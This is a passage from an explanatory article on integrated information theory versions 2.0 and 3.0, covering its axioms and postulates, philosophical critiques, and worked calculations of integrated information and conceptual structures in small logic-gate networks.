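# Integrated information theory 2.0 and 3.0: axioms, postulates and conceptual structures

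## What were versions 2.0 and 3.0 trying to explain, and how do they argue from experience to physics?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. It identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure that a physical system has from its own point of view, whether or not anyone is observing it. Consciousness here means experience of any sort, from a toothache to a dream. Tononi and his colleagues want to be able to calculate, for any physical system, whether it has experience, how much, and what the experience is like.

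Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, motivate the theory with several facts about the brain. Consciousness depends on the thalamocortical system (the cerebral cortex together with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with it) but not on the cerebellum, which has even more neurons and looks about as complicated. Consciousness also fades during sleep early in the night, although thalamocortical neurons stay as active as in quiet wakefulness. During a generalized seizure, neurons fire more intensely and in synchrony, yet consciousness nearly disappears. So neither the number of neurons nor the amount of firing can be what determines consciousness. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, add cases where the subject can't be asked about its experience, such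 as a newborn, a bat, a fruit fly, a machine, or a brain-damaged patient with one island of near-normal activity.

The first step of the argument rests on two thought experiments, which the 2008 paper repeats almost unchanged from *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004). A person and a photodiode, a very simple light sensor, both face a screen that goes on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps or stays silent. Both register the difference, yet presumably only the person sees anything. Balduzzi and Tononi attribute this to the number of alternatives that each state rules out. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one of them yields 1 bit of information. A person who sees darkness is in a state that rules out light and also every frame of every film ever made. Seeing pure darkness is as informative as seeing a busy street,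 because it rules out just as many alternatives.

A digital camera shows why having many possible states is not enough for consciousness. A chip of one million photodiodes can enter 2^1,000,000 states, or a million bits, yet few people would call the camera conscious. If the chip were cut into separate photodiodes, the camera would perform exactly as before, because no photodiode affects another. A brain cut into separate parts would break down. Balduzzi and Tononi say that when surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres between the hemispheres, experience splits in two, one for each half of the visual field.

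Both arguments depend on the reader judging that the device is unconscious. Tononi soon softened that judgment for the photodiode, writing in 2008 that "even a binary photodiode is not completely unconscious", which makes the contrast one of degree.

### The versions

Oizumi and colleagues assigned the version numbers in 2014 to distinguish their own formulation from its predecessors, so no paper from 2008 or 2009 is called "IIT 2.0". IIT 1.0 is the 2004 theory, which treated consciousness as a capacity and measured it only in stationary systems, those whose statistics stay the same over time. IIT 2.0 made integrated information a property of a system in a particular state. Balduzzi and Tononi introduced the state-dependent measure in 2008. Tononi's "Provisional Manifesto" of 2008 and a further paper by Balduzzi and Tononi in 2009 introduced qualia space, in which an experience has a shape.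 Tononi published an update in 2012, and version 3.0 followed in 2014. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) replaced its formalism with the current one in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

### The tools

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 share most of their concepts, and both apply them to toy networks. An element is a basic unit such as a logic gate or an idealised neuron, usually either on (1) or off (0). A state is the pattern of ons and offs across a set of elements at one instant. Time moves in steps, and each element has a rule that sets its output from its inputs at the previous step. An AND gate, for instance, turns on only if all its inputs were on.

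A network running on its own may visit only a few of its possible states, so watching it doesn't show what it would do from the others. The investigator therefore perturbs the network by setting it to each possible state in turn and recording the state that follows. Suppose two elements, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. With A's state written first, 00 leads to 00, 01 leads to 10, 10 leads to 01, and 11 leads to 11. These transitions define the pair's transition probability matrix, which has a row for each present state, a column for each next state, and a probability in each cell.

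Suppose the pair is now in state 10. Before we take that into account, each of the four past states has probability 1/4. Afterwards, 01 has probability 1, because no other state leads to 10. Each of these two distributions is a repertoire, and the information lies in the difference between them. A current state can rule out many past states or only a few. Oizumi and colleagues use the example of an AND gate with three inputs. If the gate is on, all three inputs must have been on. If it is off, that rules out only the past state in which all three were on, and the other seven remain equally likely.

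To test whether the pair is one thing or two, the investigator partitions it by replacing the connections between A and B with random noise. The present state 10 then fits all four past states equally well, so the repertoire returns to a probability of 1/4 for each. All the information that the pair's state carried about its past therefore depended on the connections. The camera chip has no internal connections to replace, so the same operation changes nothing.

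Version 2.0 applies these tools only to the past states that could have led to the present one, while 3.0 applies them to possible future states as well. Version 2.0 also averages over the possible inputs from outside the system, whereas 3.0 holds the outside elements fixed at their actual states.

### From two observations to five axioms

The argument from experience to physics is short in 2.0. Balduzzi and Tononi observe that there is a large repertoire of possible experiences, and that each experience appears as a whole. They conclude that a conscious physical system must have a large repertoire of states and must not be divisible into causally independent subsystems. The rest of their paper is about how to measure these two properties.

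Version 3.0 formally lists the observations as five axioms, each with a matching postulate. Oizumi and colleagues define an axiom as a self-evident truth about consciousness that, following Descartes, "cannot be doubted", and a postulate as an unproven assumption about the physical world.

| | Axiom (about experience) | Illustration | Postulate (about physical systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Consciousness exists | "I experience therefore I am" | Mechanisms in a state exist, and a system is a set of them |
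| Composition | Each experience has many aspects in combination | A red triangle on the left with a blue square on the right | Elementary mechanisms combine into higher-order ones |
| Information | Each experience differs in its particular way from other possible ones | Pure darkness differs from all the frames of all possible films | Mechanisms must make "differences that make a difference" within the system |
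| Integration | Each experience is irreducible to independent components | Seeing the word "SONO" is more than seeing "SO" on one half-page and "NO" on another; seeing a red triangle is more than seeing a colourless triangle plus a red patch | Any partition must make a difference to the causes and effects |
| Exclusion | There is one experience at a time, with definite borders and a definite grain | Experience flows at a particular speed and resolution | Only the maximally irreducible candidate counts |

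Information, integration and exclusion each apply twice, first to single mechanisms. A mechanism is any element or group of elements with a causal role in the system. Information requires that the mechanism's present state narrow down the system's possible past and future states. Integration requires that it do so in a way its parts could not match if they were cut from one another. Under exclusion, only the most irreducible of the mechanism's possible cause-effect repertoires counts as its own. A mechanism that satisfies all three is a concept.

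The same three requirements then apply to a whole set of elements. Its concepts together form a conceptual structure, which can be pictured as a constellation of points. That structure must be irreducible when the set is cut in two. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the most irreducible structure can be conscious.

Oizumi and colleagues then propose that the maximally irreducible conceptual structure of such a set is identical to its experience. The arrangement of the concepts determines the quality of the experience, or what it is like, and the degree of irreducibility, Φ, determines its quantity. This claim is much stronger than saying that the structure and the experience are correlated. If the identity holds, any system with such a structure is conscious, whatever it is made of and however it behaves, and any system without one is not.

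### Are the axioms self-evident?

Such a strong conclusion needs secure premises. In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Tim Bayne examines all five axioms. He requires that an axiom's truth be evident, on reflection, for every possible subject of experience, and that the axiom constrain a theory of consciousness. He finds that none of the five meets both requirements on any reading.

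The 2014 wording of the existence axiom states only that consciousness exists, which may be self-evident, but nearly every theory already assumes it. By 2015, Tononi and Christof Koch had reworded the axiom to state that experience exists intrinsically, independent of outside observers. This would constrain theories, but externalist philosophers, who think that what a person experiences depends partly on history and surroundings, reject it. On the information axiom, Bayne agrees that each experience is the particular way it is, but remarks that the same is true of every toaster. If the axiom means instead that seeing light requires the capacity for countless other experiences, it is challenged by people with achromatopsia, who have lost colour vision but still see light and dark.

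Composition raises the question of whether a very simple creature might have an experience with no parts. The philosopher Colin Klein noted in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne* that Tononi's faintly conscious photodiode looks like such a case. But according to Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, the theory allows an experience with a single component and forbids only an experience with none.

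Bayne argues against integration by citing associative agnosia, in which patients see the features of an object without putting them together, and the ordinary case of hearing birdsong while one's calves ache. These examples count against a strong reading, on which all the contents of an experience fuse into one meaning, but less against the claim that the birdsong and the ache belong to one experience, which seems to be what the defenders mean. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, ask the reader to conceive of an experience made of an independent flash and bang, and reply that this "flashbang" would still be a whole.

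Proponents of IIT test every axiom by trying to conceive of an experience that lacks the property, and they report that they always end up conceiving of one that has it. For exclusion, this shows only that each experience contains what it contains, since an experience with more in it would be that larger whole. The 2014 postulate also forbids a second, smaller experience in part of the same brain, which the test does not rule out. Introspection could hardly settle the matter, since the person introspecting has only the one experience to go on. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to IIT, concede that exclusion is "not obvious from introspection" and call it a reasonable assumption. Bayne worries instead that experience may be vague, since someone who glimpses a tiger probably does not see a definite number of stripes.

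The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defended the axioms in The Brains Blog symposium. Mørch takes "self-evident" to mean evident to introspection, so disagreement on other grounds, such as a prior commitment to physicalism, does not count against an axiom. Mørch also argues that scientists need some such principle to say anything about an unresponsive patient or a machine, because they can check a theory of consciousness only on people who report their experiences and on animals much like them. Bayne answered that introspection shows what one's own experience is like, and perhaps what human experience must be like, but gives no reason to think that an octopus's experience is unified. That seems right, and the need for some such principle does not show that this one is sound. Mørch granted that the issue is difficult.

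### Do the postulates follow?

A reader who accepts all five axioms still needs a reason to accept the postulates. Bayne notes that the 2014 paper describes "formalizing" and "translating" axioms into postulates and calls postulates "derived" from axioms, which suggests deduction. But the paper also defines a postulate as an unproven assumption, and the postulates cannot be deduced from the axioms anyway. Exclusion is the clearest example. The premise that my experience has definite borders does not imply anything about which set of elements those borders enclose. To reach "the maximally irreducible one", Oizumi and colleagues add the ideas that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity and that the more of a difference something makes, the more it exists, neither of which is an observation about experience.

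The more plausible reading is that the postulates explain the axioms, as rain explains wet streets. Bayne considers this reading too, but objects that we should believe an explanation only if it is better than its rivals, and the IIT literature had not considered any. Defenders have largely accepted the explanatory reading. Mørch conceded in the symposium that the translation relies on additional premises that may not be certain. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an "inference to a good explanation" and list criteria for one, including scope, precision, simplicity and testable predictions. Claiming a good explanation is more modest than claiming the best one, but it does not meet Bayne's demand for a comparison.

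Version 4.0 also revised the list of axioms. Existence became a "zeroth" axiom, the starting point for the rest. Intrinsicality, the property that experience exists for itself, became a separate axiom, and composition moved to the end. Albantakis and colleagues now claim that the list is complete. They argue that space, time, a sense of self and emotion do not qualify because one can conceive of experiences without them, and meditation, dreams or drugs can produce such experiences. The supporting assumptions are also more explicit than in the 2014 presentation. Tononi and Boly state as a separate principle that "what exists is what exists the most" and base the exclusion postulate on it, which confirms that the postulate needs a premise from outside the axioms.

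In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published both sides of a dispute over whether a theory built this way counts as science. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, replied that the theory starts from something subjective but accounts for it in objective, testable terms. Scientists may take hypotheses from anywhere if they can test them, so the starting point does not settle the dispute. Tests so far cover only part of the theory. Researchers who stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse find that its electrical response is varied and widespread in conscious people, but local and stereotyped in deep sleep and anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues count this in favour of information and integration,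 but note that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably rival theories, fit the result equally well. The result does not test exclusion or the identity claim.

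## How does version 2.0 measure integration and give an experience a shape?

Testing whether consciousness goes with integrated information requires a way to calculate that information. The 2008 calculation first measures how much a system's present state reveals about its past, then how much of that its parts, taken separately, would fail to reveal.

### Information about the past

A system's present state changes the repertoire of its past states from a uniform one, in which each state of n on/off elements has probability 1/2ⁿ, to a new one, p. Balduzzi and Tononi measure the difference as effective information, which is the relative entropy between the two:

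ei = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / (1/2ⁿ)] = n − H(p)

The sum runs over the past states s, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If only one past state could have led to the present one, no uncertainty remains and ei is n bits. If the elements fire at random, or fire regardless of their inputs, the present state rules out no past states and ei is zero.

In a system of three AND gates, each with inputs from the other two, there are eight possible states. State 110 leads to 001, 101 leads to 010, 011 leads to 100, and 111 leads to itself. The remaining four all lead to 000. If the system is in state 001, it can only have come from 110, so it generates 3 bits of information. If it is in state 000, it could have come from any of four states, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it generates 1 bit.

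### Subtracting the parts

Two copying pairs, each like A and B in the earlier example, with no connection between the pairs, have four elements and 16 possible past states. The present state picks out one of those past states, so effective information is 4 bits. But the four elements do not form a single system, because each pair accounts for 2 of those bits without the other.

Integrated information, φ, corrects for this. Balduzzi and Tononi replace the connections between the parts with noise and calculate each part's repertoire separately. Multiplying these repertoires gives a distribution q, and φ is the relative entropy between p and q. For the two pairs, p and q are identical, so φ is zero. In *On a model for integrated information*, Epasto and Nardelli (2010) proved that disconnected systems always have a φ of zero. They used a slightly different φ, the whole's effective information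 minus that of the parts (here, 4 − 2 − 2 = 0).

The answer depends on where one cuts. A cut that separates every element from its partner loses all 4 bits and misses the obvious division. The investigator therefore has to search for the minimum information partition (MIP), and a plain search for the smallest loss would be biased. Cutting off one element usually loses less than cutting the system in half, simply because one element has so little to contribute, and cutting into many parts usually loses more than cutting into few. Balduzzi and Tononi compensate by dividing each loss by

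N = (m − 1) × (maximum entropy of the smallest part)

where m is the number of parts. For on/off elements, the maximum entropy of a part in bits is just its number of elements. The undivided system is also a candidate, with its whole effective information as the loss and n as the divisor. The partition with the lowest ratio is the MIP, and φ is the loss across it *before* division.

For the three AND gates in state 001, the candidates come out as follows.

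| Partition | Loss (bits) | Divisor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided system | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three single gates | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| One silent gate against the other two | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| The active gate against the two silent ones | 4.17 | 1 | 4.17 |

The undivided system has the lowest ratio, so φ is 3 bits, the value that Balduzzi and Tononi report. The 4.17 can exceed 3 because the two silent gates, taken alone, make the wrong past seem more likely. This value of φ is a little strange, since one of the cuts loses only 1.58 bits. The normalisation determines which loss counts, and φ can jump when a small change in the network gives a different partition the lowest ratio.

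Version 2.0 uses φ to identify complexes. A set of elements is a complex if its φ is above zero and no larger set containing it has a higher φ.

### What the measure finds in small networks

Balduzzi and Tononi calculated φ for networks of about a dozen elements or fewer, and mostly considered only cuts into two parts. In several networks whose elements fire when they receive two or more spikes, φ was low when every element was silent, zero when every element was firing, and highest in between. Silent elements rule out few possible past states. When all the elements fire, each part's state is enough to determine its own past, so the whole adds no information. A similar network, built to alternate between near-silence and mass firing, reached a high φ only briefly, as activity began to spread. Balduzzi and Tononi compared these cases to coma, seizures and slow-wave sleep.

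φ also depends on a network's architecture. In a network of four-element modules with sparse links between them, each module had a φ of 1.2 bits and the whole network only 0.7. At the other extreme, every element in a homogeneous network connects to every other and applies the same rule. If each element fires when it receives an odd number of spikes, φ is 1 bit however many elements the network has. Balduzzi and Tononi also optimised a network of eight AND gates for high φ in a single state. The resulting network was irregular and densely connected, with a φ of 3.75 bits. They liken this network to the cerebral cortex, which is both specialised and interconnected, and the modular network to the cerebellum.

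Systems that behave identically can have different causal structures. Four interacting elements that count from 0 to 15 in binary have a φ of 4 bits in some states and 0.19 in others. Four elements that each replay a stored list of outputs can produce the same sequence, but their φ is zero.

The match with the brain is encouraging but loose. Nobody can calculate φ for a brain, because the number of partitions grows too quickly with the size of the system, so the comparison rests on toy networks that resemble brain states in one respect. The finding about balance also depends on the choice of gate. In a square grid of XOR gates, which fire on an odd number of spikes, φ is the same in every state and increases with the size of the grid. An n × n grid has a φ of n bits, so a million gates give 1,000 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi called grids an inefficient way to get a high φ, but they set no upper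 limit.

### The conscious grid

Networks like this became the centre of a dispute in May 2014, just after version 3.0 appeared. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that IIT "unavoidably predicts vast amounts of consciousness" in systems that nobody would seriously call conscious.

Aaronson calculates Φ forwards from inputs to outputs, whereas the 2008 measure works backwards from the present state to its causes. He splits the elements into two groups, sets one at random while holding the other at its actual state, and measures the entropy of the fixed group's next state. He then swaps the groups' roles and adds the second entropy to the first. To choose between possible splits, he divides this sum by the size of the smaller group.

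The main example is a circuit that multiplies a list of n numbers by a Vandermonde matrix, with arithmetic modulo a large prime p. This evaluates a polynomial at n points, which is how the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs work. Every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as much as possible, so all cuts tie. Aaronson could find no rule for ties, so he used only half the rows of the matrix, each of them twice. That left one best cut and a Φ of (n/2) log₂ p. With n around 10¹⁴, which existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain.

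The 2008 paper breaks ties by choosing the partition with the smallest loss before division. On Aaronson's original matrix, this gives a Φ of 2 log₂ p, the loss from cutting off one element. Repeating the rows makes the circuit less integrated, yet it multiplies Φ by n/4. Aaronson suspected that the definition was not robust, and applying the tie rule strengthens that case.

According to Aaronson's *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, Tononi replied that an abstract matrix has no Φ, and only the physical circuit that carries out the multiplication has one. The distinction matters because Balduzzi and Tononi had shown in 2008 that a single gate with eight inputs appears to generate 8 bits when it fires, but only 1 bit when built from two-input gates. Aaronson had expected this reply and answered that sparse networks called expander graphs, in which each gate has as few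 as three connections, would also integrate a great deal of information. He did not calculate Φ for one, but the XOR grid already supports the same point with simple local gates and the 2008 measure itself.

Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page response, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi agreed that a large expander network of XOR gates is conscious and added that a flat square grid is too. Tononi thinks a theory of consciousness should be judged by evidence and not by common sense, which once held that the Sun circles the Earth. As evidence, Tononi cites the cerebellum, whose removal hardly affects consciousness and whose wiring looks poorly suited to integration. Tononi also asks the reader to stare at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it contains a vast number of locations, each near or far from the others and to the left or right of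 them. Tononi argues that something physical must account for all those relations, and that a grid of connected elements could do so.

Aaronson answers that we understand the word "consciousness" only through clear cases, such as that people are conscious and walls are not. He compares a theory that gets such cases wrong to a broken thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. He also finds the treatment of the cerebellum inconsistent, because if we can't rely on intuition to judge that a grid is unconscious, we can't use it to judge that the cerebellum is unconscious. Looking at a wall may be a structured experience, he argues, but so is looking at a rope, and a single line of gates has a tiny Φ.

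The argument about the cerebellum seems only partly right to me. Patients still report normal experience after surgeons remove it, which is evidence that it lies outside the system that generates *the patient's* consciousness. IIT deserves credit for predicting that boundary. But this evidence doesn't show that the cerebellum has no experience of its own, and it doesn't support the claim that the grid is conscious, because the grid cannot report anything. The case for a conscious grid therefore rests almost entirely on the axioms and postulates.

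Aaronson doubts that these lead to Φ, since the definition kept changing. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Integrated Information*, have since tried to address this with an information measure they describe as the only one that satisfies three of the postulates, and as compatible with the rest. Two philosophers also question the link between Φ and consciousness. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, asks what it could mean for a grid to have ten times the "amount" of consciousness a person has. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, separates the claim that Φ measures integration from the claim that integrated systems are conscious. If Φ measures integration wrongly, the counterexamples may not refute the second claim.

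### From a number to a shape

Even a perfect measurement of φ would not distinguish seeing red from hearing a piercing sound. In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) try to capture the difference by examining how each connection in a complex contributes to the information the whole generates.

Version 2.0 uses a space with one axis for every possible state of the complex, so four on/off elements need 16 axes. A point in this space is a repertoire, and its coordinates are the probabilities of the 16 past states. Any subset of the complex's connections is a submechanism. Its point is found by keeping those connections, replacing the others with noise, and calculating how probable each past state is, given the present one. With no connections, every past state is equally likely, and with all of them, the point is the repertoire of the whole system.

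The submechanisms form a lattice, which records which subsets contain which. The empty set is at the bottom, the full set of connections is at the top, and each step up adds connections. Mapping the lattice into the space turns each step into a *q-arrow* from one repertoire to another. The arrow's "length" is the relative entropy between the two repertoires, which measures how much information the added connections contribute in that context. Its direction shows which past states those connections make more or less likely. The arrows together enclose a shape, the quale, which Balduzzi and Tononi identify with the quality of the experience.

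Φ, now written with a capital letter, is the height of this shape. The connections inside the parts of the MIP, taken alone, give the point that serves as the base, and Φ is the length of the arrow from there to the top. For the two unconnected pairs, the base and the top are the same point, so their joint quale is flat and each pair has its own small quale instead. An integrated network of four elements can specify exactly the same past state, also with 4 bits of effective information, but have a quale 2 bits high.

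### A silent AND gate

An AND gate that is off has the smallest interesting quale. Its two inputs had four possible past states, and the gate being off rules out only 11 (both inputs on).

| Past state of the inputs | No connections | First connection only | Both connections | Product of the two taken singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
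| 11 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/9 |

Suppose we keep only the first connection and feed noise into the other. The gate would always be off if the first input was off, and off half the time if it was on. Since the gate is off, the odds are two to one that the first input was off, and the connection contributes 0.08 bits. The second connection adds 0.33 bits, for a total of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Either connection contributes 0.08 bits alone and 0.33 bits once the other is in place, so the order doesn't matter.

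Each connection alone indicates that its input was probably off. Multiplying the two repertoires gives the last column, which still allows a 1/9 chance that both inputs were on, although the actual gate rules that out. The relative entropy between the actual repertoire and the product is 0.25 bits, and Balduzzi and Tononi call this *entanglement*, γ. It measures how much more the two connections specify together than they do separately. For comparison, they consider two elements that each make a noisy copy of one input. Each connection contributes the same 0.08 bits as before, but the joint repertoire equals the product, so γ is zero.

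In the 2009 sense, a concept is any q-arrow with γ above zero, meaning an informational relationship that cannot be split into simpler ones without loss. A mode is a q-arrow at the top of the quale that is more densely entangled than any larger one containing it. For example, adding a copying element to the AND gate gives the system two separate concepts, "not both" and "not this", and the AND gate's connections form a mode. Balduzzi and Tononi suggest that sight and hearing are large modes, with colour and shape as denser modes inside sight. Modes with no denser mode inside them would be the simplest qualities, such as red or an itch.

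The same brain area could matter a great deal or hardly at all, because a connection's contribution depends on which other connections are in place. Balduzzi and Tononi apply this to the area that responds to colour. Someone who loses this area can remain fully conscious but no longer sees red. They think a patient in a vegetative state, with little still active except this area, is also very unlikely to see red. In their terms, the colour connections make a long arrow at the top of a rich quale, but a very short arrow at the bottom of an almost empty quale.

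In version 2.0, a silent neuron helps to shape the quale because its silence excludes past states that would have made it fire. The theory therefore predicts, as most theories would not, that disabling the neuron so that it could not have fired should change the experience, even if the pattern of firing stayed the same. Physically different systems can also share a quale. For example, a silent AND gate and a firing OR gate have the same one, with on and off swapped.

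Balduzzi and Tononi work all of this out for networks of a few gates. They only sketch the qualia of sight, hearing and colour, and they acknowledge that nobody could calculate such a shape for a realistic system.

### What version 2.0 leaves out

The 2009 quale also accounts only for causes, a limit that more computing power would not remove. In a photodiode made of a sensor and a detector, the detector copies the sensor and affects nothing else in the device, yet the pair generates 1 bit. Version 3.0 also requires effects within the system, which changes the result for networks that run in only one direction.

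Version 2.0 also works from the top down. It starts with the repertoire of the whole system and looks for the best cut, so Φ is the length of a single arrow and does not reflect the rest of the shape. In the 2009 paper, two three-element systems in the same state both have a Φ of 3 bits, although their qualia differ. Oizumi and colleagues instead start from the individual mechanisms.

The deepest difficulty is the geometry. If similar experiences are similar shapes, the theory needs a measure of the distance between two points, and relative entropy is not a distance. For the silent AND gate, it is 0.415 bits from the uniform repertoire to the gate's, but infinite in the other direction, because the gate's repertoire gives zero probability to a state that the uniform repertoire allows. Balduzzi and Tononi say that relative entropy "is not a measure of length" and that their drawings are not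 to scale. Version 3.0 replaces it with the earth mover's distance, which is the same in both directions.

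## How does version 3.0 build a conceptual structure from a small network?

Oizumi and colleagues work the 3.0 calculation through on three logic gates, starting from single gates and building up to the whole. A is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one of its inputs was on. B is an AND gate. C is an XOR gate, which with two inputs turns on if exactly one of them was on. Each gate takes its inputs from the other two, and none feeds back directly to itself. At present A is on and the others are off, so the network is in state 100. The rules of the gates fix what follows each state:

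| Present state | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 000 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 001 | 111 | 100 | 110 |

PyPhi, a software package from Tononi's group, has a companion page to the paper, *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, which reproduces the main values below. In *Computing Integrated Information*, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) wrote their own code from a different starting point and got the same φ for every mechanism.

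### The causes and effects of one gate

The state of gate A alone rules out two of the network's eight possible past states. Since A is on, B and C cannot both have been off, so the past state was not 000 or 100. Each of the other six has a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/8. These probabilities are A's cause repertoire over the whole network.

To find A's effects, the investigator holds A on and replaces B and C with independent random inputs. Gate B needs both A and C to be on, so it comes on with probability 1/2. The probability would be 1/4 if A were random too, so A being on makes B more likely to be on next. It doesn't affect C's probability, because an XOR gate with one random input comes on with probability 1/2 whatever the other input is. The baseline for effects is not uniform, because with random inputs the OR gate comes on with probability 3/4, the AND gate with probability 1/4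 and the XOR gate with probability 1/2.

Version 3.0 compares repertoires by their *earth mover's distance*. This treats each distribution as piles of earth, one for each state, and measures the least total work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. The work for each move is the amount of probability moved times the number of elements whose state differs, so moving the same amount from 00 to 11 takes twice as much work as moving it from 00 to 01.

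Only B and C matter for A's causes. The uniform distribution gives each of their four joint states a probability of 1/4, while A's cause repertoire gives 00 a probability of 0 and the other three 1/3 each. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 1/12 from 00 to each of 01, 10 and 11. Each move is weighted by the number of elements that change, so the first two contribute 1/12 each and the third contributes 2/12. The total, 1/3, is A's *cause information*. On the effect side, a quarter of the probability moves from "B off" to "B on", which changes one element, so A's *effect information* is 1/4.

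Oizumi and colleagues chose this distance because, for the system itself, it should matter whether states differ in one element or two. The results are not in bits, so they cannot be compared directly with values from version 2.0. For the three-input AND gate in the first section, PyPhi gives a cause information of 1.5 when the gate is on and 0.21 when it is off.

The *cause-effect information* of A is 1/4, the smaller of its two values. Version 3.0 takes the smaller value because an element must both affect the network and be affected by it. If a gate receives input from the network but sends nothing back, an outside observer could use its state to learn about the network's past, but that state does not affect any other element. A gate driven only from outside affects the network, but nothing in the network affects it. The minimum is zero in both cases.

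Multiplying the two values would also give zero in both of these cases, so the cases don't show that the minimum is the only suitable measure. Oizumi and colleagues concede that other measures may fit them. Albantakis and colleagues later defended the minimum with the general principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

### Testing whether the information is irreducible

To test integration, we cut the mechanism off from part of its causes or effects. If the mechanism is a single gate, the cut can only divide the set of elements the gate is linked to. For example, to test A's causes among B and C, we can replace the connection from C to A with noise. A being on is then evidence only about B, which was on with probability 2/3, while C was equally likely to have been on or off.

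| Past state of B and C | Connections intact | Connection from C cut |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two distributions are the same except that 1/6 of the probability has moved between 01 and 00. These states differ in one element, so the loss from the cut is 1/6. By symmetry, cutting the connection from B instead also loses 1/6, and cutting both loses 1/3. The minimum information partition is the cut with the smallest loss, so φ for these causes is 1/6. The tie between two cuts doesn't matter because the rest of the calculation uses only the size of the loss.

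### Choosing the purview

A purview is the set of elements over which the investigator calculates A's causes, and B and C were only one possible purview. Three elements give seven possible purviews in the past and seven in the future. The *core cause* of a mechanism is its cause repertoire over the past purview with the highest φ, and its *core effect* is its effect repertoire over the future purview with the highest φ.

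Oizumi and colleagues explain this choice with a neuron that has two strong inputs and four weak ones. One could say the strong inputs made it fire, or the strong inputs and some of the weak ones, or all six together with stray receptors and cosmic rays. Under exclusion, only the set with the highest φ is the cause, and here that set is the two strong inputs.

For gate A, this rule leaves a tie between three past purviews: B, C and BC. Any past purview that includes A has a φ of zero, because A has no connection to itself to cut. A being on raises the probability that B was on from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives the purview B a φ of 1/6. The same is true of C, and BC also has a φ of 1/6. Oizumi and colleagues break such ties by choosing the largest purview, because it gives information about more elements for the same irreducibility. The core cause of A is therefore over BC.

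Krohn and Ostwald argue for the smallest purview, on the ground that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. Either choice leaves φ at 1/6, but the repertoire over BC is 1/3 away from the uniform distribution, while the repertoire over B or C alone is 1/6 away.

B is the only future purview of A with a nonzero φ, so A's core effect is on B, with a φ of 1/4. The φ of a concept is the smaller of its cause and effect values, so the concept of gate A has a φ of 1/6. Its content is roughly that B or C was on, and that B is now more likely to turn on.

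### Six concepts in sixteen dimensions

The investigator repeats this procedure for every mechanism, including pairs and the whole trio. A pair contributes to the conceptual structure when its joint state has causes and effects that its members lack separately. For example, if A is on and B is off, C will be on next. Neither state alone changes the odds for C, so AB has an effect of its own.

AC is the only one of the seven mechanisms that is not a concept. Because C is off, B will be off at the next step and A is less likely to come on. A's state adds nothing to either effect, so the pair can be split without loss and its φ is zero.

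The other six mechanisms form the conceptual structure. This structure lies in a space with 16 axes, one for each of the eight possible past states and eight possible future states. Each concept is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities in its core cause and core effect, and Oizumi and colleagues picture it as a star whose size represents its φ. Elements outside a concept's purview keep their baseline probabilities. The *null concept* is a reference point that marks where a mechanism would lie if it provided no information.

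*Conceptual information* measures how far the whole constellation is from the null concept. Each concept contributes its φ multiplied by the sum of the distances of its cause and effect repertoires from their baselines. For gate A, this is 1/6 × (1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.10.

| Concept | Core cause over | Core effect over | φ | Distance from null concept | φ × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BC | B | 1/6 | 7/12 | 0.10 |
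| B | AC | A | 1/6 | 7/12 | 0.10 |
| C | AB | AB | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| AB | ABC | C | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| BC | AB | A | 1/3 | 5/4 | 0.42 |
| ABC | ABC | AC | 1/2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The last column adds up to 2.11, PyPhi's value for the network's conceptual information. The trio ABC accounts for almost half of it. Its state has only two possible causes, 001 and 110, and no smaller mechanism narrows down the past as much.

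### Cutting the whole network

Two unconnected networks could together have a large constellation, so a large constellation does not guarantee a high Φ. The next step is to cut the network in two and see how much of the constellation remains.

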